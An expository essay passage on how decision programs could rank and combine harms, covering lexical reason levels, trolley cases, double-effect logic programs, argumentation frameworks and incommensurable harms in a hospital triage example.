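Joe Horton presents a related problem as a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation. On some versions of the view, a losing group can win after both groups gain claims, even though it gains fewer and weaker claims than its rival. On other versions, two groups can each lose to a rival group, yet win when they are combined and compared with the two rivals combined. Hart argues in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that the dilemma is not fatal.

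### Counting reasons level by level

A designer can rule out rings by sorting reasons into fixed levels of importance. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014) study several rules of this kind in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*. The rules require only a ranking of reasons, not numerical weights.

Their simplest rule looks only at the most important reasons for and against the two options. It treats a reason against one option as a reason for the other, and it declares a tie if both sides have a reason at the top level, which produces too many ties. For example, if two gyms are both very expensive and one is also badly located, the rule treats them as equally good because price matters more than location and counts against both. A better rule cancels any reason that applies to both options before comparing them, so it prefers the gym with the better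 location.

The most decisive rule also cancels different reasons at the same level. For option a and level λ, the program calculates

s_λ(a) = reasons for a at level λ − reasons against a at level λ

It compares the options at the highest level where their scores differ and chooses the one with the higher score. *Formal Raising* counts violated principles in a similar way, but this method also includes reasons in favour.

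In one example, Luc chooses between two holidays. The first has one strong reason for it, its beautiful landscapes, and two strong reasons against it, a high price and an airline with a terrible reputation. The second has one strong reason against it, its location in an undemocratic region, and three weak reasons for it, a tennis court, a pool and a disco. Both holidays score −1 at the top level. At the next level the first scores 0 and the second scores 3, so Luc chooses the second.

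A more cautious version counts the reasons for and against separately. It does not settle Luc's choice, because the first holiday has more strong reasons both for and against it.

Dubois and colleagues prove that strict preference is transitive under all their rules, so no rule can produce a ring. They also show that the most decisive rule is equivalent to adding numbers if the gaps between levels are large enough. For example, one death and a thousand injuries give 1,001 reasons. If each injury has a weight of 1,001 and the death has a weight of 1,001², or 1,002,001, the injuries add up to 1,001,000 and the death outweighs them. With more injuries, the designer would have to increase the weights.

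In the health service example, the rule avoids the ring but contradicts one of the judgements that produced it. If the designer puts death and paraplegia on the top level and lost hands below, P defeats both A and H, and the program accepts P. But a single case of paraplegia then outweighs any number of lost hands. If the designer moves lost hands to the top level too, enough of them outweigh a death.

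The rule also counts all reasons on a level equally, so two cases of paraplegia outweigh one death. A designer who thinks it should take more cases can assign numbers within the level, as utility classes do. With headaches on a lower level, this matches the answers of most of Voorhoeve's respondents without creating a ring. The designer still has to draw a sharp line somewhere between paraplegia and headaches, as with any lexical levels.

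Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues (2008), in *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons*, tested whether people reason this way. They asked 62 adults to make 33 choices about trading stamps from a fictional country. Some stamps were rare and valuable, and others were common. The most decisive rule predicted 77% of the answers and fitted every participant better than the seven alternatives. A rule that counted reasons without considering their importance did much worse.

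The experiment gives only limited support for using the rule to compare harms. Neither side ever had more than four common stamps, so the experiment did not test whether a very large number of minor reasons could outweigh a major one. Of the participants, 21% refused to give up even four common stamps for a rare one. Each participant also weighed gains and losses to a single collection, whereas the dispute about aggregation concerns harms to different people.

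Participants also seemed to give losses more weight than gains. The rule predicts that people will be indifferent between swapping one rare stamp for another and doing nothing, but only 35% were. Another 34% preferred to do nothing, and 28% said they could not decide and were unwilling to choose at random.

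## Moral reasons that severity leaves out

Whichever rule a program uses to combine harms, it treats two cases alike if the harms in them are the same. People often judge such cases differently. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, a large man is standing on a bridge over the track, and the only way to save the five people is to push him in front of the trolley. His body will stop the trolley, but he will be killed.

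In the footbridge case, a program can build an argument for pushing the man, based on the five deaths this would prevent, and an argument against it, based on the one death it would cause. These arguments have the same strengths as those for and against diverting the trolley, so a program that compares only severity will push the man if it would divert the trolley.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors to a website about moral dilemmas. On average across countries, 81% would divert the trolley and 51% would push the man. In a third case, the "loop", the trolley turns onto another track, where a worker's body stops it before it can reach the five. On average, 72% would divert the trolley in this case. The order of the three cases was the same in all 42 countries. The visitors were volunteers,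 and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the order is probably more reliable than the percentages.

About half of these people would push the man, so a program that pushes him is not obviously wrong. But a designer who wants a program to divert the trolley and not push him needs a reason other than severity.

### What could make pushing worse

One candidate is the difference between killing and letting die. Foot compared a trolley driver, who must run over either one person or five, with a judge who can prevent five deaths in a riot by framing and killing an innocent man. The driver kills someone either way, whereas the judge would kill one person instead of letting five die. Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains. A bystander who diverts the trolley also kills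 one person instead of letting five die, yet diverting it still seems permissible to most people. The distinction between killing and letting die therefore cannot fully explain the difference between the switch and footbridge cases.

Another candidate is that pushing uses the man's death as a means. At the switch, the five would survive even if the side track were empty. On the footbridge, they survive only because the trolley hits the man. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, list six trolley cases with the judgements that most participants in earlier psychological research gave:

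| Case | What happens to the one person | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The trolley hits him on a side track | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes him, and his body stops the trolley | Impermissible |
| Loop | His body slows the trolley on a looping side track | Impermissible |
| Man in front | He dies in front of a heavy object that slows the trolley | Permissible |
| Drop man | A switch drops him from a bridge, and his body stops the trolley | Impermissible |
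| Collapsing bridge | He dies on a bridge that falls and stops the trolley | Permissible |

Awad and colleagues mention physical force against the victim as another reason people find pushing less acceptable. But nobody touches the victim in the drop-man case, and participants still judged it impermissible. Harm as a means fits all six judgements, but it fits the later survey less well, because 72% of respondents would sacrifice the person in the loop case.

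Consent can also matter. If the man on the bridge asked someone to push him, the death toll would stay the same, but one objection to pushing him would disappear. Consent alone does not distinguish the two standard cases, since the person on the side track has not agreed to die either. It may matter more when a plan uses someone's body.

Finally, people have special duties to certain other people. Parents who don't feed their child only let the child die, but few people would consider this better than killing. Promises create such duties too. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the grasshopper starves if the ant refuses to share its food. Bench-Capon points out that the refusal would break a promise if the two had agreed to take turns working. The harm to the grasshopper is the same with or without the agreement.

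### The case for ignoring the difference

Consequentialists deny that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The philosopher James Rachels supported this view with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought Jones behaves just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing in itself is no worse than letting die.

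Shelly Kagan objects that a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in every pair of cases. Warren Quinn argues that killing is harder to justify than letting someone die, but he does not claim that an unjustified killing is always worse. Similarly, he says, the police need less justification than a private citizen to enter someone's home, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad. If Quinn is right, a program cannot use a measure of how bad an outcome is to determine how much justification is needed to cause it.

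Derek Parfit used the bystander case to argue that a threat's current direction gives no reason against redirecting it. Frances Kamm replied with a version with five people on each track. The two options tie when ranked by deaths, but it seems clear that the bystander should leave the switch alone.

The two trolley cases could also be alike in that both actions are wrong, a view Thomson came to in 2008. She imagined that the bystander could also turn the trolley onto themselves, and argued that someone unwilling to do this may not turn it onto a stranger. The philosopher Fitzpatrick replied that morality cannot demand such a sacrifice, but that the reasons for minimising the damage remain strong.

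The survey by Awad and colleagues suggests that some people are reluctant to endorse such sacrifices because they could lose others' trust. Earlier research found that people who endorse them seem less trustworthy to others. Awad and colleagues found less support for sacrifice in countries where it is harder to form new relationships, and where losing someone's trust may therefore do more harm. But the correlation was about as strong for the switch (0.67) as for the footbridge (0.64), so it does not explain why people treat the two cases differently.

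In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading language models disagreed about the footbridge case, both in their verdicts and in the moral theories they relied on, so asking a model would not settle the matter.

### Writing the manner of death into the outcome

A designer can keep ranking outcomes but describe them in more detail. The designer could rank "one person dies as a means of saving others" as worse than "five people die", and "one person dies as a side effect" as less bad. The program would then divert the trolley but not push the man.

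Pereira and Saptawijaya add this kind of detail in a logic program, but use it to exclude actions rather than rank them. Each way of saving the five is labelled `i_kill` if it involves an intentional killing and `ni_kill` if it does not. In a variant where the footbridge also has a heavy rock on it, the program's output is to push the rock.

However, someone has to assign these labels. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object that this puts the moral conclusion into the description of the facts. Under the footbridge rule, a killing is intentional if a human stops the train and dies, but nothing in those facts shows why. The programmer also has to write a new model for every case.

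In the loop case, the verdict depends on how intentional killing is defined. Kamm's principle of triple effect distinguishes acting *in order to* cause a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. It permits diverting the trolley towards a man who is already on the loop, but not diverting it onto an empty loop and then pushing a man into its path. Pereira and Saptawijaya implement this principle by changing the definition of intentional killing. Diverting the trolley towards the man on the loop then becomes permissible, although he dies in the same way under either definition.

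Treating such killings as bad outcomes to minimise also creates a problem. Suppose two other people are each about to push someone off a bridge, and the program can stop them only by pushing a third person. One death as a means is less bad than two, so the program pushes. A designer can prevent this by ranking only the program's own killings as especially bad, but the ranking then depends on who acts as well as on what happens. It no longer measures severity in the ordinary sense, because the victim dies whoever does the pushing.

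### A program for double effect

Berreby and colleagues try to derive the manner of death from cause and effect. Their program applies the doctrine of double effect, which sets four conditions for an action with both good and bad effects:

- The action itself is good or morally indifferent.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
- The agent intends only the good effect.
- The good effect is at least equivalent to the bad one.

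One part of the program describes the world without moral judgements. The trolley starts on the main track, with five people further along it, one person on the side track and one on the bridge. The program can either throw the switch or push the person on the bridge. It works out what each action would cause and what each event would prevent. An event E₁ prevents E₂ if E₁ removes a condition that E₂ needs, E₂'s other conditions hold, and E₂ does not happen.

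The moral rules form a separate part. An event is undesirable if it violates a right, such as a right to stay alive. The rule that separates the two trolley cases is:

A is impermissible if A causes E₁, E₁ prevents E₂, and both E₁ and E₂ are undesirable.

If the program pushes the man, the trolley hits him and stops before reaching the five. One undesirable crash has prevented another, which makes pushing impermissible. If the program throws the switch, the switch prevents the crash with the five. The later crash on the side track prevents nothing undesirable, so this rule does not apply.

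The program then compares the numbers of people involved and permits only throwing the switch. If five people were on the side track and one on the main track, it would not permit throwing the switch either.

This improves on assigning labels by hand, because the same moral rules can apply to a new arrangement of tracks and people. However, Berreby and colleagues simplify the doctrine by combining its conditions about means and intention, so the program cannot distinguish a bystander who wants to save the five from one who wants to kill the person on the side track. The rule also seems to forbid diverting the trolley in the loop case, which most people in the larger survey accepted.

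In Kamm's case with five people on each track, the program's numerical condition would permit diverting the trolley for no benefit, because five deaths are not more than five. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) avoids this by requiring the benefits to exceed the harm "by a significant amount", but a designer then has to decide what counts as significant.

### Rules that no ranking can override

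A designer can forbid certain actions outright instead of ranking some deaths as worse than others. Pereira and Saptawijaya's program first rules out every option that involves an intentional killing, then compares the number of deaths in each remaining option. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* likewise adds forbidden states, such as a breach of data protection law, to its utilities.

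*CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning in language models, contains a footbridge prompt with two ranked rules. The higher rule prohibits direct physical harm to humans, and the lower one requires minimising the number of humans harmed. A model that follows this ranking will not push the man. Whether it may divert the trolley depends on whether killing someone that way counts as "direct" harm.

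In ASPIC+, a designer could write the ban as a strict rule, such as "if an action uses someone's death as a means, do not do it". If the facts are certain, no argument from severity can defeat the resulting argument. If the facts are uncertain, another argument can still attack the claim that the death is a means.

Such rules also apply in situations that their designers did not foresee. Bench-Capon and Modgil give the example of a park with bollards that keep vehicles out for the safety of visitors. If a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, which defeats the rule's purpose. A ban on pushing has a similar problem, because it would still apply if pushing one man could save a million people.

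A designer can add exceptions to a rule, but listing them all in advance is hard. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore want programs to be able to break rules by reasoning from the values behind them. This makes a program more flexible but removes the guarantee that made a strict rule attractive.

### From "less bad" to "permitted"

The argument for pushing assumes that a less severe outcome justifies the action that leads to it. A designer can leave the ranking of deaths alone and attack this step:

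- A₁: if nobody pushes the man, five people will die instead of one. Choose the less severe outcome. So push.
- A₂: pushing will kill the man. Do not kill. So do not push.
- A₃: the man's death is the means of saving the five, so the rule in A₁ does not apply.

A₁ and A₂ attack each other, and the severity ranking favors A₁. But A₃ undercuts A₁, and in ASPIC+ an undercut succeeds regardless of the ranking, so A₃ defeats A₁. A₂ then has no undefeated attacker. The grounded extension is {A₂, A₃}, and the program does not push. In the switch case, the death is a side effect, so there is no A₃ and the program diverts the trolley as before. A causal analysis like Berreby and colleagues' could supply the premise of A₃.

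This repair makes the explanation clearer, because the program can keep the premise that five deaths are worse than one and give the reason why that is not enough. The repair also allows for consent. If the man has volunteered, an argument from his consent can undercut A₃ and so reinstate A₁.

Because A₃ has no strength to compare, it defeats even the argument for saving a million people. The designer can add an argument that defeats A₃ when enough lives are at stake, but must then choose how many are enough. If the threshold is a thousand lives, one additional person in danger can change the verdict from "do not push" to "push".

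### Ranking moral theories

A value-based framework can use a separate value to represent a reason that does not concern severity. In Jeromela's tunnel dilemma, the two values are the moral theories of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and deontology, which judges them by rules. Ranking by the number of deaths would make the self-driving car turn, killing the motorcyclist but sparing the car's passenger and the drunk driver.

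Jeromela sets out seven arguments:

| Argument | Theory | Accepted if consequentialism ranks first | Accepted if deontology ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: never take an action that kills | Deontology | No | Yes |
| b: change lanes if fewer people will die | Consequentialism | Yes | No |
| c: staying also leads to a death, the passenger's | Deontology | No | No |
| d: a death through inaction is less bad than a killing | Deontology | Yes | Yes |
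| e: protect the passenger, or people will not buy these safer cars | Consequentialism | No | Yes |
| f: the drunk driver may cause another accident if spared | Consequentialism | No | No |
| g: that accident is uncertain, but the motorcyclist's death is certain | Consequentialism | Yes | Yes |

Arguments a and b attack each other. In addition, c attacks a, d attacks c, e attacks d, b attacks e, f attacks b, and g attacks f. Nothing attacks g, so the program accepts g and rejects f under either ranking. If consequentialism ranks first, a's attack on b fails, so the program accepts b and the car turns. If deontology ranks first, b's attack on a and e's attack on d both fail. The program then accepts d, which defeats c, so it also accepts a and the car stays in its lane.

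The second result is flawed because the program accepts both a, which forbids the car to turn, and e, which requires it to protect its passenger and therefore to turn. Jeromela acknowledges that deontological arguments could reasonably attack e, but leaves these attacks out to keep the example manageable. If a attacked e, the program would reject e. A missing attack can thus affect which arguments the program accepts as much as the ranking does.

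Ranking two whole theories is also too crude for the footbridge case. A program that ranks consequentialism first would divert the trolley and push the man, while one that ranks deontology first, with a rule against any action that kills, would do neither. A designer who wants the program to divert the trolley but not push the man needs more specific values. For example, "do not use people as a means" could rank above "save the most lives", which in turn ranks above "do not kill as a side effect". This works in both cases, but it again makes the top value absolute.

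### Permitting and requiring

The approaches so far mostly treat a reason as having one kind of strength. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker that gives each reason two kinds. A reason's justifying weight is how strongly it helps to make an option permissible, and its requiring weight is how strongly it helps to make the alternative impermissible.

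In their main example, a child is trapped in a burning building. Someone can rescue the child and suffer severe burns, stand by and watch, or leave to keep a promise to meet a friend at a café. Avoiding burns has only justifying weight, because it can excuse a person from the rescue but does not oblige them to stay outside. Saving the child has both kinds of weight.

The program compares the options in pairs. Option x is permissible against option y if

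justifying weight for x ≥ requiring weight for y

| Option | Compared with | Its justifying weight | The other's requiring weight | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Standing by | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| Café | Rescue | 525 | 100 | Yes |
| Rescue | Café | 100 | 25 | Yes |
| Rescue | Standing by | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Standing by | Café | 0 | 25 | No |
| Standing by | Rescue | 500 | 100 | Yes |

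An option is permitted overall if it is permissible against every other option. In the argumentation framework, each option is an argument that attacks any option impermissible against it. Here the café option attacks standing by, and there are no other attacks, so the program permits the rescue and the café but not standing by.

A ranking by severity would require the rescue, since a child's death is worse than burns. Yu and colleagues' model can represent the common view that suffering such burns to rescue the child is admirable but optional. This result depends on the weights. If the burns were minor and had a justifying weight of 50 instead of 500, the café would have a justifying weight of 75 and standing by would have 50. Both are below 100, so the rescue would be the only permitted option. It would also be the only permitted option for a robot for which burns gave no excuse.

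The model could also give different verdicts in the two trolley cases. Suppose that saving the five has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 100. If the objection to diverting has 200 of each, the program may divert but does not have to. If the objection to pushing has 600 of each, the program may not push. These numbers are invented and only encode the judgement that pushing is harder to justify, which someone would still have to defend.

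A program must also choose among the permitted options. Yu and colleagues suggest comparing how far each option's justifying weight exceeds the other's requiring weight. In their custody case, the father has 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother has 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody. In the burning building, the café would have 525 − 100 = 425 and the rescue 100 − 25 = 75, so the program would choose the café. That seems the wrong way to choose between a permissible act and a heroic one. A ranking of harms might work better, if the program applied it only after working out which options are permitted.

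### Three kinds of agent

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon compares programs based on rules, consequences and virtues. He applies all three to the fable of the ant and the grasshopper.

The simplest kind of program is rule-based. The designer can remove forbidden actions from the list of options, for example by making it impossible to play in summer. This works well in small, closed systems such as electronic marketplaces, where designers can foresee every situation. Elsewhere, following the rules could lead to disaster. In Bench-Capon's example, a driver hits a pedestrian because swerving would mean crossing to the wrong side of the road, and having obeyed the rules would be a poor excuse.

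A consequentialist program searches through possible futures and scores them, much as a chess program does. It can handle larger problems than a list of rules, but only if the designer's model is complete. For example, an ant that did not consider that the grasshopper might have a gun may refuse to share and get shot. The program's reasons can also be hard to find among the many factors in its scoring function.

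Bench-Capon found few if any programs based on virtue ethics, so he proposed one. It uses value-based argumentation and ranks human needs from basic ones, such as food, to higher ones, such as self-fulfilment. An agent is selfish if it puts its own higher needs above someone else's more basic needs, and altruistic if it does the reverse. By this standard, the ant should share its food, although justice can be a reason to refuse.

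He considers this design the most suitable for situations a designer cannot fully foresee, because other agents can contribute arguments. For instance, the grasshopper can tell the ant about the gun, though it can also lie. The program can explain its choice by naming the arguments it accepted and the values it preferred. People may find this explanation easier to judge than a score.

The comparison is theoretical and does not test the three designs against each other, and it was made by a researcher who helped to develop value-based argumentation. Ranking needs would not settle the footbridge case either, because the man and the five people all have the same basic need to stay alive. The designer would have to add a value that distinguishes pushing the man from diverting the trolley.

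## When two harms cannot be compared

Some harms are hard to rank even after a designer has decided which reasons count. Suppose a hospital program has to assign the only free surgical team to either Tom or Maria. Tom will lose both legs if the team doesn't operate on him, and Maria will go blind if it doesn't operate on her. Many people would hesitate to call either harm worse, or to call the two equally bad.

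### Four situations that look alike

A designer who cannot say how two harms compare could be in any of the first three situations below. People often confuse the fourth situation with the second.

| Situation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | Each harm is at least as bad as the other |
| Incommensurable | Neither harm is worse, and they are not equally bad |
| Unknown ranking | The harms may have a ranking, but the designer does not know it |
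| Lexical priority | One harm is worse, and no amount of the other outweighs it |

The confusion comes partly from the word "incommensurable", which some philosophers also use for lexical priority, where one value outranks any amount of another. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) gives the example that the use of one's limbs might be worth more than any amount of eating chocolate. A program can act on that ranking. Chang herself uses the word for values that have no common unit of measurement. Such values can still be ranked, so the lack of a common unit is no obstacle for a program that needs only an order.

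A choice between two harms can be painful even when the harms are commensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a Nazi guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. The two deaths may be equally bad, and the choice is still terrible. Regret doesn't reliably show that harms are incommensurable either, since people can regret losing something irreplaceable even when they clearly chose the better option.

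Whether two harms can be compared also depends on the measure. Blindness and the loss of both legs may have a clear ranking by cost of treatment or effect on income. A designer could use one of these measures to rank them, but the program would then be comparing costs or incomes instead of overall severity.

### The small-improvement argument

The standard argument for incommensurability starts from an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, so the careers are not equally good.

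The same argument works for harms. Suppose that Maria will also get a bruise if the team does not operate on her.

1. Blindness is neither worse nor less bad than losing both legs.
2. Blindness with a bruise is worse than blindness alone.
3. Blindness with a bruise is not worse than losing both legs.

If blindness and the loss of both legs were equally bad, the second premise would make blindness with a bruise worse than losing both legs. This contradicts the third premise, so the two harms are not equally bad. By the first premise, neither is worse than the other, so they are incommensurable.

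Some philosophers reject the first premise. They think one of the harms is worse and people just don't know which. Adding a bruise to one harm would not remove that ignorance, so people would still hesitate. The test can therefore rule out equality, but it cannot distinguish incommensurable harms from harms whose ranking is unknown.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, takes the opposite view, using the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother. Wang argues that the choice would still be hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. This is a good reason to think that the difficulty does not come from uncertainty about the consequences. But the student could know all the consequences and still not know which were worse, so the example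 does not refute the view that a ranking exists.

### Parity and vagueness

Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument rules out the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) but thinks there is a fourth, which she calls parity. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, but they still seem comparable.

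To support this, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before. It starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and Chang thinks a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. If so, every earlier sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart too. One could object that many small differences might add up to a difference in kind, as they seem to between headaches and deaths.

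John Broome instead explains such cases by vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even when we know how many hairs they have. Similarly, "worse than" may have borderline cases. For example, it may be neither true nor false that blindness is worse than losing both legs.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His argument relies on a "collapsing principle", which for harms would be:

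If it is false that Y is worse than X, but not false that X is worse than Y, then X is worse than Y.

Suppose that Maria's and Tom's harms are incommensurable when Maria has no bruises, that enough bruises would clearly make her harm worse, and that the boundary between these cases is vague. In a borderline case, it is false that Tom's harm is worse but not false that Maria's is. The principle then implies that Maria's harm is worse, so the case is not borderline. Therefore, if the boundary must be vague, the harms next to it cannot be incommensurable.

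Several philosophers have proposed counterexamples to the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that they weaken Broome's argument. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz also doubts the principle and gives a formal model that allows for both incommensurability and vagueness. In his account, two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one.

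Rabinowicz's account allows several rankings of the same harms, and vagueness leaves several ways to make "worse than" precise. On either view, a designer could give the program a set of rankings instead of choosing one.

### The same defeats

The hospital program can build two arguments:

- Argument M: without surgery, Maria will go blind. So operate on Maria.
- Argument T: without surgery, Tom will lose both legs. So operate on Tom.

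The team can treat only one patient, so M and T attack each other. Whether the harms are equally bad or incommensurable, neither argument is stronger, so both attacks succeed. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and the preferred extensions are {M} and {T}.

Adding a bruise to one side reveals the difference:

| Relation between the two main harms | No bruise | Bruise for Maria | Bruise for Tom |
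|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | {M} or {T} | {M} | {T} |
| Incommensurable | {M} or {T} | {M} or {T} | {M} or {T} |
| Lexical priority for blindness | {M} | {M} | {M} |

An unknown ranking would produce the same results as incommensurability if the designer leaves the pair unranked.

The program needs a partial preorder to produce the second row. A partial preorder can rank blindness with a bruise as worse than blindness alone, and leave both unranked against the loss of legs, without violating transitivity. A total preorder or a single numerical scale cannot do this, because it must rank any two harms as equal or one as worse. If blindness and the loss of legs both score 80 and a bruise scores 0.1, adding the bruise to one of them is enough to change who gets the surgery.

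A designer might try to avoid this by ignoring any difference smaller than, say, 5 points. The bruise would then no longer break the tie. But the program would also treat blindness and blindness with a bruise as equal, and could give Maria a bruise for no reason.

Wang points out that listing the Pareto-optimal options, a common alternative to a single score, has a similar problem. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is better in one respect without being worse in another. The list would include both operating on Maria and operating on Tom whether the harms were equal or incommensurable. It would include both even if one harm were clearly worse, as long as the program measured sight and mobility separately.

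### Blocking defeaters

García and Simari's *Defeasible Logic Programming* distinguishes two kinds of successful attack. An attacking argument is a proper defeater if it is better than the part of the argument it attacks, and a blocking defeater if neither is better. The system normally ranks the more specific argument higher, but a designer can use another criterion, such as severity. Under that criterion, M and T would block each other because their harms cannot be compared.

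The distinction affects whether a side can win by having more arguments. In one example, Hobbes is a tiger and so presumably dangerous. He is also a baby and a pet, and each is a reason to presume he is not dangerous. None of the three arguments is better than another. If the program let the pet argument block the tiger argument, the baby argument would stand, and the conclusion that Hobbes is not dangerous would win because it had two arguments against one. García and Simari prevent this with a rule that only a proper defeater can counter a blocking defeater, so whether Hobbes is dangerous remains undecided.

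In the hospital example, this rule would keep M and T deadlocked even if operating in Maria's ward also saved a second patient's sight, as long as each patient had a separate argument. Someone who thinks two people going blind is worse than one person losing both legs would have to put both cases of blindness into a single argument.

The rule can also keep one undecided question from leaving another undecided. García and Simari imagine that Nixon lives in Chicago, where people presumably own guns but pacifists presumably do not. As in the Nixon diamond, he is presumably a pacifist because he is a Quaker and presumably not one because he is a Republican, so whether he is a pacifist is undecided. In several other systems, this also leaves undecided whether he owns a gun. In García and Simari's system, the argument that he owns one succeeds, because the objection to it depends on his being a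 pacifist and the Republican argument blocks that claim.

This makes the system more decisive but can be dangerous when the objection concerns a serious harm. If there is balanced evidence on whether a patient is allergic to a drug, the system would, by the same reasoning, dismiss the allergy as an objection to giving the drug.

The system answers a question with YES, NO, UNDECIDED or UNKNOWN. It answers UNDECIDED if it can establish neither a claim nor its opposite, and UNKNOWN if the claim uses a term that is not in the program. Equal harms, incommensurable harms and harms with an unknown ranking would therefore all lead to UNDECIDED.

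### Cautious and permissive acceptance

When a program has several extensions, it also needs a rule for which arguments to accept. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) gives the two usual definitions. An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every extension, and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. With preferred extensions, M and T are both credulously accepted, but neither is sceptically accepted.

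Permissive acceptance suits choices better than facts. If one scan indicates that surgery can still save Maria's sight and an equally reliable scan indicates that it cannot, the program should not arbitrarily accept either result. But if it has to choose between two patients and neither choice is worse, it may be reasonable to choose either. Prakken, in *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, proposes a system that combines grounded and preferred semantics so that a program can be cautious about facts and permissive about actions.

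### Reporting the case or asking a person

The simplest response is for the program to report that it has no verdict. *Formal Raising* does this when its violation counts are tied. A person can then decide, the designer can add principles, or the program can use a criterion that has nothing to do with ethics. Drechsler and Plump warn that hiding such cases behind an arbitrary tie-breaker would give "a false impression of ethical certainty". They also want to collect the reports to find where the principles need more work.

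However, their program compares actions with a total preorder, so it can treat two actions as tied but not as incomparable. Suppose a designer gives equal priority to protecting sight and protecting mobility. The program reports that its principles do not settle the choice between Maria and Tom. If the designer then adds a low-priority principle against causing bruises, this trivial principle breaks the tie and the program chooses Maria. Drechsler and Plump mention partial orders as a possible extension, which could solve this problem.

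A report is also of little use if nobody acts on it in time. While the surgical team waits, Maria may go blind and Tom may lose his legs.

Asking a person works best when decisions are rare and slow. Wang notes that a self-driving car might face many hard choices on one trip, and that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the car's purpose. *The Specification Trap* (2025) likewise objects that asking a person about every decision does not scale.

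People can instead choose a general policy in advance. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of ways to balance deaths, regional fairness and transport distance. The researchers eliminated policies that were worse than another in some respect and better in none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen, the program can rank patients for each liver without further human input. The policy still fixes a trade-off between fairness and deaths, but people chose that trade-off openly.

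Asking many people to compare pairs of harms creates another problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that when developers collect preference data to align AI systems, people usually have to choose one option and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. Wang gives the example of someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. The data look the same whether this person already preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it after thinking about the choice.

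Wang doubts that adding "incommensurable" as an answer would help, since most people do not distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty. A survey could instead ask each question twice, the second time adding a small extra harm, such as a bruise, to one of the two harms. Only people who were indifferent should then change their answer. Some people do seem to notice the difference, such as the participants in the stamp-trading experiment who could not decide but were unwilling to choose at random.

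### Picking either option

Whether a program may pick either patient depends on what makes a choice reasonable. One view, optimisation, requires an option at least as good as every alternative. Another, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximisation, requires only that no alternative is better. Under both views, the program may pick either patient if the harms are equally bad, but if the harms are incommensurable, it may do so only under maximisation. A program that uses only the defeats between arguments cannot follow optimisation, because the defeats are the same whether the harms are equally bad or incommensurable.

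According to *The Specification Trap*, breaking ties arbitrarily means giving up the claim that a system is aligned with human values. This seems too strong, since a random choice between incommensurable harms does not contradict the ranking and gives both patients an equal chance. But the stakes matter. Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, though it often seems wrong in a case like that of Sartre's student. People can sometimes resolve such choices by thinking until they form a preference. Wang argues that an AI system would have to change its own objectives to do the same, and that it is unclear whether developers should allow this.

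Picking can go wrong when a program chooses repeatedly. Suppose the program first decides to operate on Tom, which leaves Maria blind. The schedule then changes so that it could operate on Maria instead, but Tom would lose his legs and get a bruise. That harm cannot be compared with Maria's blindness, so the program may switch. After another change, it may switch back to a plan that leaves Maria blind with two bruises. Each switch seemed permissible, but the result is worse than the original plan.

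Broome answers a similar problem about careers by saying that choosing one option over another also means choosing it over anything worse than the rejected option. The program can follow this rule if it records the outcomes it has rejected. When it first chose to operate on Tom, it rejected the outcome in which he loses his legs, so it should also reject the outcome in which he loses his legs and gets a bruise.

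Risk creates a different puzzle, which the philosopher Caspar Hare introduced. Suppose a program has two plans, and their results depend on which of two equally likely conditions holds:

| Plan | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Maria goes blind | Tom loses both legs |
| Y | Tom loses both legs and gets a bruise | Maria goes blind and gets a bruise |

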